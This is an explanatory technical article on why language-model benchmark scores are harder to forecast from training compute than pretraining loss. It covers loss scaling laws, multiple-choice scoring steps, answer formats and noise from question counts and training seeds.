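# Why task performance is harder to predict from scale than loss

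## What loss and benchmark scores measure, and what it means to predict them

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and gives a probability to each token that might come next. A token is a word or part of one. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Later stages, together called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions or reason at length. The model before post-training is called the base model.

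A large pretraining run is so expensive that a developer usually gets only one attempt, and so wants to know beforehand how good the model will be. Developers can forecast the run's loss rather well, but they are much worse at forecasting how the finished model will do on a given test.

Cross-entropy loss, or simply loss, measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The pretraining loss is the average over all tokens, measured in nats, and lower is better. A model with a loss of 2 nats does about as well as if it picked at random from seven equally likely tokens each time. Validation loss is the same average on text held out from training, and its value depends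 on which text the developer picks.

The compute of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the usual estimate is C ≈ 6ND. For each token, every parameter takes part in two operations when the network makes its prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and four more when the corrections are calculated. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared this estimate with a detailed count for six model sizes and found that the two agreed to within about 10%.

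A benchmark tests a finished model on a fixed set of questions with known answers. Answering them is a downstream task, as opposed to predicting text. MMLU, which appears often in this literature, has multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python programs. The most common score is accuracy, the fraction of questions the model gets right. On a multiple-choice test, the accuracy expected from random guessing is called the chance level, which is 25% when each question has four options.

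### The scaling law for loss

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to smaller training runs, that gives loss or a score as a function of compute, parameters or data. The form that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed has become the standard one for loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Scale cannot remove it, because text is not fully predictable even in principle. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, because even a perfectly trained network of that size falls short of the ideal. The third is the loss added by stopping training after D tokens. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. With α near 0.35, each doubling of the parameters removes about a fifth of the second term, so further doublings keep reducing the loss, but by less each time.

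Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and searched for the five constants that best fit the measured losses. They compared predicted with measured loss on a logarithmic scale, using a penalty (the Huber loss) that keeps a few outlying runs from dominating the fit. The search can get stuck in a poor solution, so they ran it from each point on a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result.

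It went wrong all the same. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the runs from the colours of a published plot, set five outliers aside and refitted the law. They found that the original search had stopped too early, and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their corrected law is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

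The table applies it to four models, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the most efficient ratio under these constants.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10^18 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 3.439 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
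| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |

A developer who had trained only the first three models, and knew their losses but not the law, could still predict the loss of the fourth. With the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, compute alone determines the loss, and the law is very nearly a floor plus a single power of C. On such a curve, each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, the loss falls by a fixed fraction of the previous drop. The first hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.909 and the second by 0.399, which is 0.439 times as much. The third should therefore lower it by 0.439 × 0.399 = 0.175, to 1.956. The formula gives 1.955. Continuing this pattern indefinitely gives a floor of 1.819, close to the true value of 1.817.

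The three losses in the example came from the formula, so they carry no noise. If the third had been measured 0.02 too high, at 2.151, the same arithmetic would have forecast 1.993, which is off by nearly twice as much. How much an error grows depends on the extrapolation gap, the ratio between the compute of the model being predicted and that of the largest model in the fit, which is 100 in this example. The same effect appears on real data. The losses predicted from the original and corrected constants agree to within 0.001 for the 1-billion-parameter model in the table but differ by 0.06 for the 100-billion-parameter model.

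### How good the loss forecasts are

The best-known forecast of this kind is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss on its internal code, which was not in the training set. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, a power law in compute with a floor c, to the losses of models trained in the same way with no more than about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using partial results from that run. OpenAI chose loss because it tends to be less noisy than other measures, and reports that the forecast matched the final loss "with high accuracy". It also forecast the pass rate on part of HumanEval, which is harder. Outsiders cannot verify most of this because the report does not disclose the model's size or training compute.

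A more recent forecast is easier to check, because the developers registered it before the run and have released the checkpoints, the saved copies of the models. FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a copy of the model card for a family of research models from the Marin project, describes the forecast. It used runs with 300 times less compute to predict the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens to within 0.2%. That percentage makes the forecast look slightly better than it is, because most of the loss is a floor that scale can't reduce. Under the corrected constants above, such a model would have a loss of 2.04, of which only 0.22 lies above the floor. The error is therefore about 2% of the part that scale can still change, which is still very good.

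Two recent papers used the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues to test how well fits to smaller runs predict the loss of larger ones, and they got different results. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a power law to the 221 runs with at most 4 billion parameters and predicted the larger models with an average error of 1.34%, or 0.79% with a more flexible curve. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, split the same runs by compute, with a 50-fold gap between the small runs and the large ones. They found that the standard formula described the small runs well but predicted the large ones noticeably worse, and that its predictions got worse as the gap widened. The two results are probably compatible, because Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of many sizes at each compute budget. Splitting the runs by size therefore leaves some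 of the highest-compute runs in the fit, which makes the extrapolation short.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show that small runs can leave the loss curve uncertain at larger scales. They fitted the standard law to four published sets of small runs using the standard method, then looked for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in the fit, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that difference arose because the search stopped short of the best fit, but in a synthetic example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. The predictions of loss itself differ much less, because the curve is so flat at that end that a small change in loss takes a large change in compute. In the worked example, removing a tenth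 of the remaining loss above the floor takes 1.8 times the compute.

Loss forecasts work well when the developer keeps the training recipe fixed and measures carefully, but they become less accurate as the gap between the measured runs and the predicted run grows. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that changing the data or optimisation can shift the curve itself, which error bands around the old curve don't account for.

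### Why a task score is harder

Loss changes continuously with the probabilities a model assigns. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.30 and a wrong answer 0.40, and more training brings these to 0.38 and 0.39. The loss on the right answer has dropped from 1.20 to 0.97, a large improvement, but the model still gets the question wrong because the wrong answer is still more probable. A further change in the probabilities, perhaps too small to notice in the loss, then raises the score on that question from 0 to 1.

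Loss is also an average over a validation set that can hold millions of tokens, so random variation on individual tokens mostly averages out. A benchmark may have only a few hundred questions, and on a test of 200, each is worth half a percentage point. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) points out a subtler problem, which is that the probability that decides a benchmark answer belongs to one particular question, whereas the scaling law describes an average over a corpus. The average can change smoothly with scale even if the probabilities for individual items change erratically.

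Developers usually measure loss on text much like the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues could even use the training loss in place of a test loss, because the runs did not exhaust the corpus and each new batch was in effect a fresh test. A benchmark question, by contrast, has its own format and depends on a narrow set of facts or skills. The training text may contain a great deal about these or almost nothing, and the average loss gives little indication of which.

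Finally, training minimises loss directly, and test accuracy improves only as a by-product. The same 0.01 reduction in loss could come from better arithmetic or from better prediction of where commas go.

Some task scores can still be predicted from loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to check whether each score followed a simple curve as a function of validation loss. They found that 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. This figure comes from one collection of models and tasks, so it shouldn't be treated as a general rate, but the tasks did include well-known benchmarks.

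### Three meanings of prediction

People who disagree about whether task performance is predictable are sometimes talking about different problems. One of these problems is extrapolation, where a developer has a training recipe (an architecture, a data mix and training settings) and wants to predict how well it will perform with more compute. The GPT-4 and Delphi forecasts are examples. The developer knows everything about the small runs and controls the large one.

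A forecast can also be used to rank candidate recipes. The developer only needs to know which recipe will be best at full size, so the forecast can be wrong about every value and still be useful if it gets the order right. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, used models of 4 million to 268 million parameters to study where in the network to put the normalisation layers, which keep the internal signals at a steady size. They found that putting them before each block works best as models grow, a question that had taken the field years to settle. They favour such qualitative conclusions because extrapolating the loss compounds small errors, but even qualitative conclusions depend on very thorough tuning of the small models.

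When recipes use different training data, their pretraining losses are not comparable, so the developer must choose a common validation text to rank them. That choice can change which recipe ranks higher. In the 2025 paper by Lourie and colleagues, models trained on the RedPajama corpus looked better at a question-answering task than models trained on the C4 corpus when the validation text was C4, but worse when it was programming code.

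The last problem is forecasting a model that someone else is building. The forecaster must guess the compute and data before applying a scaling law, so the forecast's error can come from the guesses as well as the law. Before GPT-4's release, one outsider estimated its loss and used that estimate to predict an MMLU accuracy of 79.4%. The model scored 86.4%, according to the *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4*. This seven-point error is weak evidence about scaling laws, because OpenAI had inputs that the outsider lacked.

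From here on, prediction means extrapolating one recipe to more compute, unless stated otherwise. This is the easiest of the three cases, and if a task score is still hard to predict, missing information about the recipe cannot be the reason.

Several steps separate a base model's loss from the score its developer publishes. A scoring rule converts the model's probabilities into right or wrong answers. The limited number of questions and random variation between training runs add noise. Averaging over many tasks gives a smoother trend but hides how scores on individual tasks change. On some tasks, the score falls, changes direction or jumps as scale increases. Models with equal loss can score differently because they were trained on different data, which may include the test questions. Post-training and the methods used to run the model then change the score further.

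## How multiple-choice scoring weakens the link between loss and accuracy

To score a base model on a multiple-choice question, evaluators usually compute the probability it gives each option as a continuation of the question and count the most probable option as its choice, rather than asking it to write an answer. A few steps of arithmetic turn these probabilities into the published accuracy. In a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Schaeffer and colleagues followed individual questions through those steps and measured how closely the score still tracked compute after each one.

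### From log probability to accuracy

For a question with K options, the model gives option i probability p_i and the correct option probability p_c. It also gives probability to every other text that could follow the question, so the K probabilities usually add up to far less than 1.

The chain begins with ln p_c, the log probability of the correct answer. Its negative is the loss on the words of that answer, so ln p_c is the quantity in the chain most closely related to pretraining loss.

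Exponentiating gives the answer probability:

p_c = exp(ln p_c)

This step loses no information, because taking the logarithm reverses it, but it changes the shape of the curve. Increasing the log probability of the answer by 1 raises its probability from 0.002 to 0.007 if the model started at −6, but from 0.14 to 0.37 if it started at −2. Steady progress in log probability can therefore look like a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb in probability.

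The evaluator then sets aside every text that is not one of the options and rescales what remains. The result is the answer share:

s_c = p_c / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_K)

This step is the first to include the wrong options in the calculation. It also removes the absolute level of probability, so we can't tell from the share alone whether the options together held 5% or 50% of the model's probability.

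Two common scores start from the shares. The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on checking weather forecasts, adds up squared errors:

B = (1 − s_c)² + the sum of s_i² over the wrong options

The Brier score is 0 when the correct option has all the probability and 2 when a single wrong option has it all, so lower is better. It depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options, but it reduces all K probabilities to one number, so different divisions can produce the same score.

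Accuracy on one question is 1 if the correct option has a larger share than every wrong option, and 0 otherwise. The size of the lead does not affect the score, so a correct share of 0.26 with the rest split evenly among three wrong options counts for as much as a correct share of 0.97. Comparing the original probabilities would give the same result, because dividing them all by the same total does not change their order.

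The table takes one four-option question through the chain for a small model and a larger one.

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.07, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Negative log answer probability | 3.91 | 2.81 |
| Answer share | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Brier score | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

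The larger model gives the correct answer three times the probability, which greatly improves the loss. But the total for the wrong options also tripled, from 0.03 to 0.09, so the answer share did not change. All of that increase went to one wrong option, which now has a probability of 0.07, compared with 0.06 for the correct answer. The larger model therefore gets the question wrong, although the smaller model got it right. If the larger model had given each wrong option 0.03 instead, it would have chosen the correct answer with the same answer probability and answer share. Forecasting accuracy on this question therefore requires forecasting the probability of the strongest wrong option as well as that of the correct one.

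A little algebra shows why the answer share is harder to forecast than the answer probability. If W is the total probability of the wrong options, then

ln(s_c / (1 − s_c)) = ln p_c − ln W

The left side is the log odds of the answer share. The right side is the difference between two quantities that both tend to rise with compute. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options usually rose together on several benchmarks, probably because the wrong options are also plausible text. A model that has learned that a question calls for the name of a rock or a metal gives more probability to all such names.

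Subtracting one quantity from another that rises at a similar rate cancels most of the trend but not the noise. Suppose that ten times the compute raises ln p_c by 1.1 and ln W by 0.9, each with random variation of about 0.2. The log answer probability then rises by more than five times its noise. The log odds of the share, ln p_c − ln W, rise by only 0.2, and if the two variations are independent, the noise grows to about 0.28. The trend is now smaller than the noise, even though the model has made the same progress on the correct answer.

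### How much each step weakens the relation with compute

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of openly released models from 2023 and 2024, none larger than 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. In some cases, such as Cerebras-GPT, they compared finished models of different sizes. In others, such as OLMo, they compared checkpoints of a single model, so more compute meant more training tokens.

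For each question and model family, they calculated the correlation between compute and the model's score on that question, and repeated this for each quantity in the chain. A correlation of 1 means the score rises consistently with compute, and a correlation near 0 means compute doesn't help predict the score. Each benchmark therefore had a distribution of correlations, with one value for each question.

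Their main example is ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. In every model family they looked at, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log answer probability, but only about 40% did when it was the answer share. Converting log probability to probability, the step between these two scores, didn't change rank correlations because it keeps the models in the same order. Switching from the answer share to the Brier score made little or no difference, but switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again.

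The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Ranked by how strongly they correlated with compute, the quantities came out in this order:

log answer probability ≥ answer probability > answer share ≥ Brier score > accuracy

To see how general this was, Schaeffer and colleagues summarised each distribution in four ways, including its mean and median, and checked the order for each combination of benchmark, family and summary. The order held at least 82.4% of the time with Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line. It held at least 85.6% of the time with Spearman's rank correlation and at least 90.4% with Kendall's.

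Part of the final drop, to accuracy, comes from correlating a score that can only be zero or one. If only the largest of eight models gets a question right, the results are perfectly ordered by size, yet the rank correlation between accuracy and compute is only 0.58. This can't explain the drop from answer probability to answer share, because both vary continuously. That fall, from 90% to 40%, is better evidence that the wrong options are responsible.

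The 40% figure probably also understates how many questions behave regularly. If the answer share on a question falls steadily as compute grows, its correlation is near −1, below the 0.75 threshold, even though a forecaster could predict it quite well. Each correlation is also calculated from only 6 to 13 models or checkpoints, so individual values are rough. Schaeffer and colleagues did not fit curves to the smaller models and test them on the larger ones, so their correlations show the step where regularity weakens but not how large a forecast's error would be.

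How much the wrong options matter depends on the answer share. If it is above 0.5, the correct option wins however the rest is divided. On a four-option question, if it is below 0.25, some other option must have more, so the answer is wrong. The outcome depends on the division among the wrong options only when the answer share is between 0.25 and 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues write more broadly that any share below 0.5 carries little information about accuracy, but with four options, the outcome is uncertain only in the upper half of that range. A model that has only just begun to beat chance is likely to have many questions in this range. The problem should shrink as a benchmark becomes easy, because the model then gives most correct answers a share well above 0.5.

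### Why the Brier score does not help

Accuracy on each question is either 0 or 1, so a natural remedy is to replace it with a score that changes continuously. Earlier research found that an apparently sudden gain in ability can look gradual when measured with scores such as the Brier score. When a small shift in probability moves the correct option into first place, accuracy on that question jumps from 0 to 1, but the Brier score barely changes.

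But the Brier score is calculated from the shares, after the step that weakens the link most. The shares don't preserve the absolute level of the answer probability, so no formula applied to them can recover it. The Brier score also depends on how the wrong options divide the remaining share. With an answer share of 0.40 on a four-option question, it is 0.48 if the wrong options split the rest evenly and 0.72 if one of them takes it all. In the worked example, it worsened from 0.48 to 0.59 even though the answer probability tripled.

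A curve can be smooth and still be hard to predict. If it rises and falls as models grow, a forecaster who has seen only its first half will not know where it goes next.

### Whether shifts among wrong options average out

Developers usually care about accuracy on a whole benchmark rather than on one question. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging over many questions doesn't cancel the effects of probability shifting among wrong options, although it usually cancels random errors. Accuracy is not a linear function of the probabilities, so when probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect depends on whether either was close to beating the correct answer. They support this with an example of such a shift rather than a measurement of whole-benchmark scores, so the argument should be tested.

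If a benchmark has 1,000 four-option questions, a model could give the correct option a 0.40 share of the probability across the four options every time. On 700 questions, the wrong options get 0.20 each, so the model is right. On the other 300, one wrong option gets the remaining 0.60, so the model is wrong. Accuracy is 70%. If the split were 400 and 600 instead, accuracy would fall to 40%, although the average shares of the correct and wrong options would be unchanged. So the argument is correct in one respect, because a forecaster who knows only these averages can't work out the accuracy.

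A benchmark's overall accuracy can be stable even when results on individual questions are erratic. In the example with 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, suppose the next larger model has an independent 70% chance of answering each question correctly. About 210 questions then go from right to wrong and about 210 from wrong to right, but the score typically moves by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

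This cancelling depends on results on different questions changing independently. If a larger model learns a common misconception or a general preference for longer answers, results on many questions shift in the same direction, and so does the average. The cancelling also depends on the mix of the two kinds of question changing gradually with scale. Neither condition follows from the scoring formula, so how often they hold can only be learned from data on trained models.

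### Averages within one training recipe

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, provide such data. At Apple they trained models of up to 17 billion parameters with one architecture, one set of training rules and one data mixture, which was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. They then compared each model's accuracy on whole benchmarks with several proxy metrics, which are quantities that vary more smoothly than accuracy and might serve to forecast it. These included the log answer probability, the Brier score and the validation loss on several bodies of text. For each pair they fitted a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

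accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × proxy + b))

The constant a sets how steep the curve is, and b sets where it rises.

Krajewski and colleagues found that the curves fit very closely, with an R² (the fraction of the variation in accuracy that the curve accounts for) above 0.95 for nearly all the proxies. On ARC Challenge, where so many individual questions had lost their relation with compute, R² was 0.987 for the log answer probability and 0.994 for the Brier score. On MMLU, R² for validation loss was lower, at around 0.97.

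Validation loss on C4, a corpus of web pages, gave an R² of 0.991 on ARC Challenge, slightly higher than log answer probability did. C4 loss contains no information about the four options of any science question, so it could not have tracked accuracy this well if the wrong options had been pushing average accuracy up and down from one model to the next.

An R² of 0.99 is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the models differed greatly in ability. The typical error of these fits was about 1 percentage point, so an R² that high means the accuracies had a standard deviation of about 9 points. Even so, ARC Challenge has 1,172 questions, so an error of 1 point is a net miss of about 12 questions, which is small compared with the number of questions whose individual results can change.

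The two studies do not contradict each other, because Schaeffer and colleagues looked at individual questions, while Krajewski and colleagues looked at the fraction answered correctly. If each question turns from wrong to right at a particular value of the loss, the results of models with higher loss do not show where that change will come. But the value differs between questions. If most of these values lie near the middle and fewer lie towards the extremes, the fraction of questions that a model answers correctly follows a smooth S-shaped curve as the loss falls, much like the logistic curve. A few questions that flip back and forth between right and wrong change this curve little, provided that they flip independently.

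Both groups compared models only within a family or recipe, so the averaging explains most of the difference between their results. However, the smooth curve may not extend to other recipes. Two models with the same loss and data mixture have probably learned much the same facts and misconceptions, so the strength of the wrong options varies with the loss, but this may not hold when the data differ. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4 alone, accuracy on several general question-answering tasks still rose smoothly with compute, but accuracy on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

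Even when a proxy fits accuracy closely, a developer making a forecast must first predict the proxy from compute and then convert it into accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues tried this with the log answer probability as the proxy, fitting on runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicting runs with at most 6.7 times as much compute. With the logistic conversion, the mean absolute error (the average distance between predicted and measured accuracy) was 4.7 points, although the curve had fitted the smaller runs with a typical error of only 1.7 points. They attribute the larger error to first-stage errors growing in the second stage, and prefer a formula that predicts accuracy directly from compute. Averaging over a benchmark removes much of the disorder that wrong options cause among single questions, but a developer's forecast can still miss by several points for other reasons.

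### Scoring the answer text or the option letter

So far, an option's probability has meant the probability of its text. Another common way of asking the same question can give a very different curve. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) describes both methods as part of a proposed standard for testing language models.

One example is a question about what the Earth's core mainly consists of, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In full-answer scoring, the model is given only the question. The evaluator puts each option in the answer's place and compares the probabilities of the four texts. In option-letter scoring, the model is given the question and all four options, labelled A to D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters. People usually take such tests in this second format, but it is an unusual kind of text for a base model to continue, and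 small models cannot reliably answer questions in it.

Gu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7B-0424 throughout its training, using the same MMLU questions in both formats. With letters, it stayed at chance until it had seen about 400 billion tokens, then climbed past its full-answer score. With full answers, it was above chance early on and levelled off later. Training a model of this size on 400 billion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND estimate. If a developer scores letters and all their small runs stop well short of this, they see only a flat accuracy of 25% and have no upward trend to extrapolate.

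The same contrast appears between models. On ARC Challenge, the weakest 8 of the 15 base models in the OLMES study scored close to chance with letters and above it with full answers. Llama 3 70B, a much stronger model, scored 93.7% with letters but only 69.0% with full answers, nearly five times as many errors. Full-answer scoring has limits that a better model cannot overcome. The prompt leaves out the alternatives, so the model cannot compare them, and an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense on its own.

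Developers have published scores in both formats under the same benchmark name. Gu and colleagues collected some of these scores for ARC Challenge and added their own results. The full-answer scores below are from the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, and the option-letter scores are from Meta's description of Llama 3. Both sources used 25 worked examples before each question, while OLMES uses five.

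| Model | Full answer | Option letter | OLMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 | 78.6 | 79.3 |

Going from Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 13B gains 6 points with full-answer scoring and 14 with letter scoring. Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B look equal with full-answer scoring but are 11 points apart with letter scoring. If a curve fitted to small models' full-answer scores were used to predict a large model's letter score, the error would be big, but it would come from comparing two different tests rather than from a failure of scaling laws.

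OLMES deals with the problem by running both formats and keeping the better score. This serves its purpose of giving both weak and strong models a meaningful result, but it is less suitable for extrapolation. The curve of better scores bends where the two formats' curves cross, and small runs below that point give little indication of how steep the curve will be above it.

The letter format also changes which step between loss and accuracy weakens the link. Once a model has learned the format, it should give nearly all its probability to the letters on offer, so the answer share is almost the same as the answer probability. Dividing by the options' total probability, which weakened the correlations in the study by Schaeffer and colleagues, then changes very little. But the log probability of a letter is much less closely related to pretraining loss than the log probability of an answer's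 text. To predict "B", a model needs to know the answer and connect it with its label, and it can learn to make that connection late in training, as OLMo did. Accuracy still depends on the wrong options in the same way as before.

### Correcting for the length of the answer

Full-answer scoring also requires deciding how to handle answer length. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long option tends to lose to a short one regardless of meaning. Evaluators correct for this in several ways, and Gu and colleagues compared four rules.

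| Rule | Score of an option |
|---|---|
| No correction | log probability of the option after the question |
| Per token | the same, divided by the number of tokens in the option |
| Per character | the same, divided by the number of characters in the option |
| Relative to no question | log probability after the question minus log probability after the word "Answer:" alone |

The choice of scoring rule can change the scale at which models start to get a question right. Suppose the correct option has four tokens, each with probability p, and the strongest wrong option is a single token with probability 0.1. With no length correction, the correct option wins only when p⁴ is greater than 0.1, which requires p to be above 0.56. With the per-token rule, p only has to be above 0.1. If p rises steadily as models grow, they start to get the question right at a much smaller scale under the per-token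 rule. A benchmark contains many such questions with different answer lengths, so changing the rule can shift and reshape its accuracy curve without any change in the models.

The rule that compares an option's probability with and without the question corrects for unusual wording rather than length. The correct option may be "whirlpool bath" where most people would write "bathtub", and a model gives it a low probability even when it would give "bathtub" a high one. Subtracting the option's log probability after the bare word "Answer:", without the question, removes this handicap, but that log probability also changes with scale. The score is then a difference between two log probabilities that both change with scale, much like the log odds of the answer share.

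No scoring rule was best on every benchmark. Across the 15 models, the per-character rule gave every model its highest score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the best rule for every model was the one that compares an answer's probability with and without the question. On MMLU, these two rules were best about equally often. OLMES therefore fixes one rule for each benchmark, and the chosen rules scored within about a percentage point of the best one. When fitting a scaling curve, using the same rule throughout matters more than which rule is used.

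Krajewski and colleagues found their close fits on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag using full-answer scoring with the per-character rule. This setting makes trends easier to fit because even small models score above chance. Their results do not show that letter scores on the same questions would have been equally regular.

### Generated answers

The explanation based on wrong options applies to tests with a fixed list of answers. When a model writes a short program or the solution to a mathematics problem, there is no list of options over which to calculate the correct answer's share of the probability. The grader checks the finished text, and the number of possible wrong texts is unlimited. Schaeffer and colleagues studied only multiple-choice tests and left open whether similar steps separate loss from scores on generated answers. They also cite research in which scores from the two kinds of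 test often disagreed.

On a multiple-choice question, the log answer probability is an obvious proxy metric because the evaluator knows the exact text of the right answer. But on HumanEval, where the model generates code, many different programs can pass the same tests, so the probability of one solution may be a poor predictor of the chance that the model writes a working program. Krajewski and colleagues note that it is not obvious which proxy to use for generated answers like these, or how to convert it into a pass rate.

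## Noise in benchmark scores and in small training runs

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a model that scores 50% on it could easily score 46% or 54% on another 164 problems of the same kind. This adds random error to the scores that a developer fits a curve to. Training adds more, because two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models. Mistakes in the answer key and badly chosen training settings add errors that repeating the test cannot remove.

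### The number of questions

Suppose that a benchmark's n questions are a random sample of all the questions its designers could have written, and that a model would get a fraction p of all those questions right. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and p, is then

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points on a test with 1,000 questions and 3.9 points on one with 164. About 95% of the time, the measured score is within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, which is 3.1 points on the larger test and 7.7 on the smaller one. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

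Errors of this size can hide a trend. If a small model solves 10% of HumanEval and a model with ten times the compute solves 14%, the gain is 4 points, with a standard error of 3.6 points if the two errors are independent. A straight line through the two scores predicts 18% after another tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of about 6 points. In practice the uncertainty is somewhat smaller, because both models answer the same problems and an unusually easy set raises both scores.

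The formula can also underestimate the standard error. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recalculated the standard errors on two popular benchmarks to account for such groups and found that they could be more than three times what the formula gives. The formula fails on very small tests. A model that solves none of 20 problems gets a standard error of zero, although it might well solve one of the next 20. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

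### Seeds and checkpoints

Two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds (the numbers that fix random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data) get slightly different scores. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* by training ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the initial weights. They saved 21 checkpoints of each model and calculated how much the ten scores varied at each checkpoint.

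The table shows some of their results in percentage points. The score is the mean at the end of training, and the other two columns are averages over all stages. The sampling error is their 95% interval divided by 1.96, which makes it comparable with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Deviation across seeds | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
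| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU, option letter | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, full answer | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Madaan and colleagues correctly conclude that variation across seeds is generally well below the 95% interval. But that interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so the difference is smaller when seed variation is compared with one standard error. On BIG-Bench Hard and on MMLU with option letters, the seed affects scores more than the choice of questions does.

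On these two benchmarks, the deviation across seeds exceeds the sampling error by more than half. That would be impossible if the results on different questions varied independently from seed to seed, so a change of seed must shift the results on many questions together. Such shifts cancel less in a benchmark average than independent ones would. On MMLU, this may be because a model that cannot yet use the answer letters tends to pick the same one throughout, and which letter it picks varies with the seed.

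*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most runs of the same size developed very similarly, but a few were clear outliers. A developer who trains each size only once can't recognise an outlier, and a single outlier can distort a curve fitted to a handful of runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds for 1.3-billion-parameter models, even with the data order fixed, although HellaSwag scores were fairly stable.

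Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a narrower set of examples, may be even noisier. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error of its 1,000-question benchmark. Until then, the project had treated differences smaller than this variation as real effects of changes to the recipe.

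Scores also vary within a single run. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), three copies of a 1.6-billion-parameter model shared the first 90% of their training and saw different data only in the last tenth. Their scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, still ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. Even without such a split, scores change from one checkpoint to the next. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. A developer who publishes the last checkpoint therefore gets a score from that range more or less at random.

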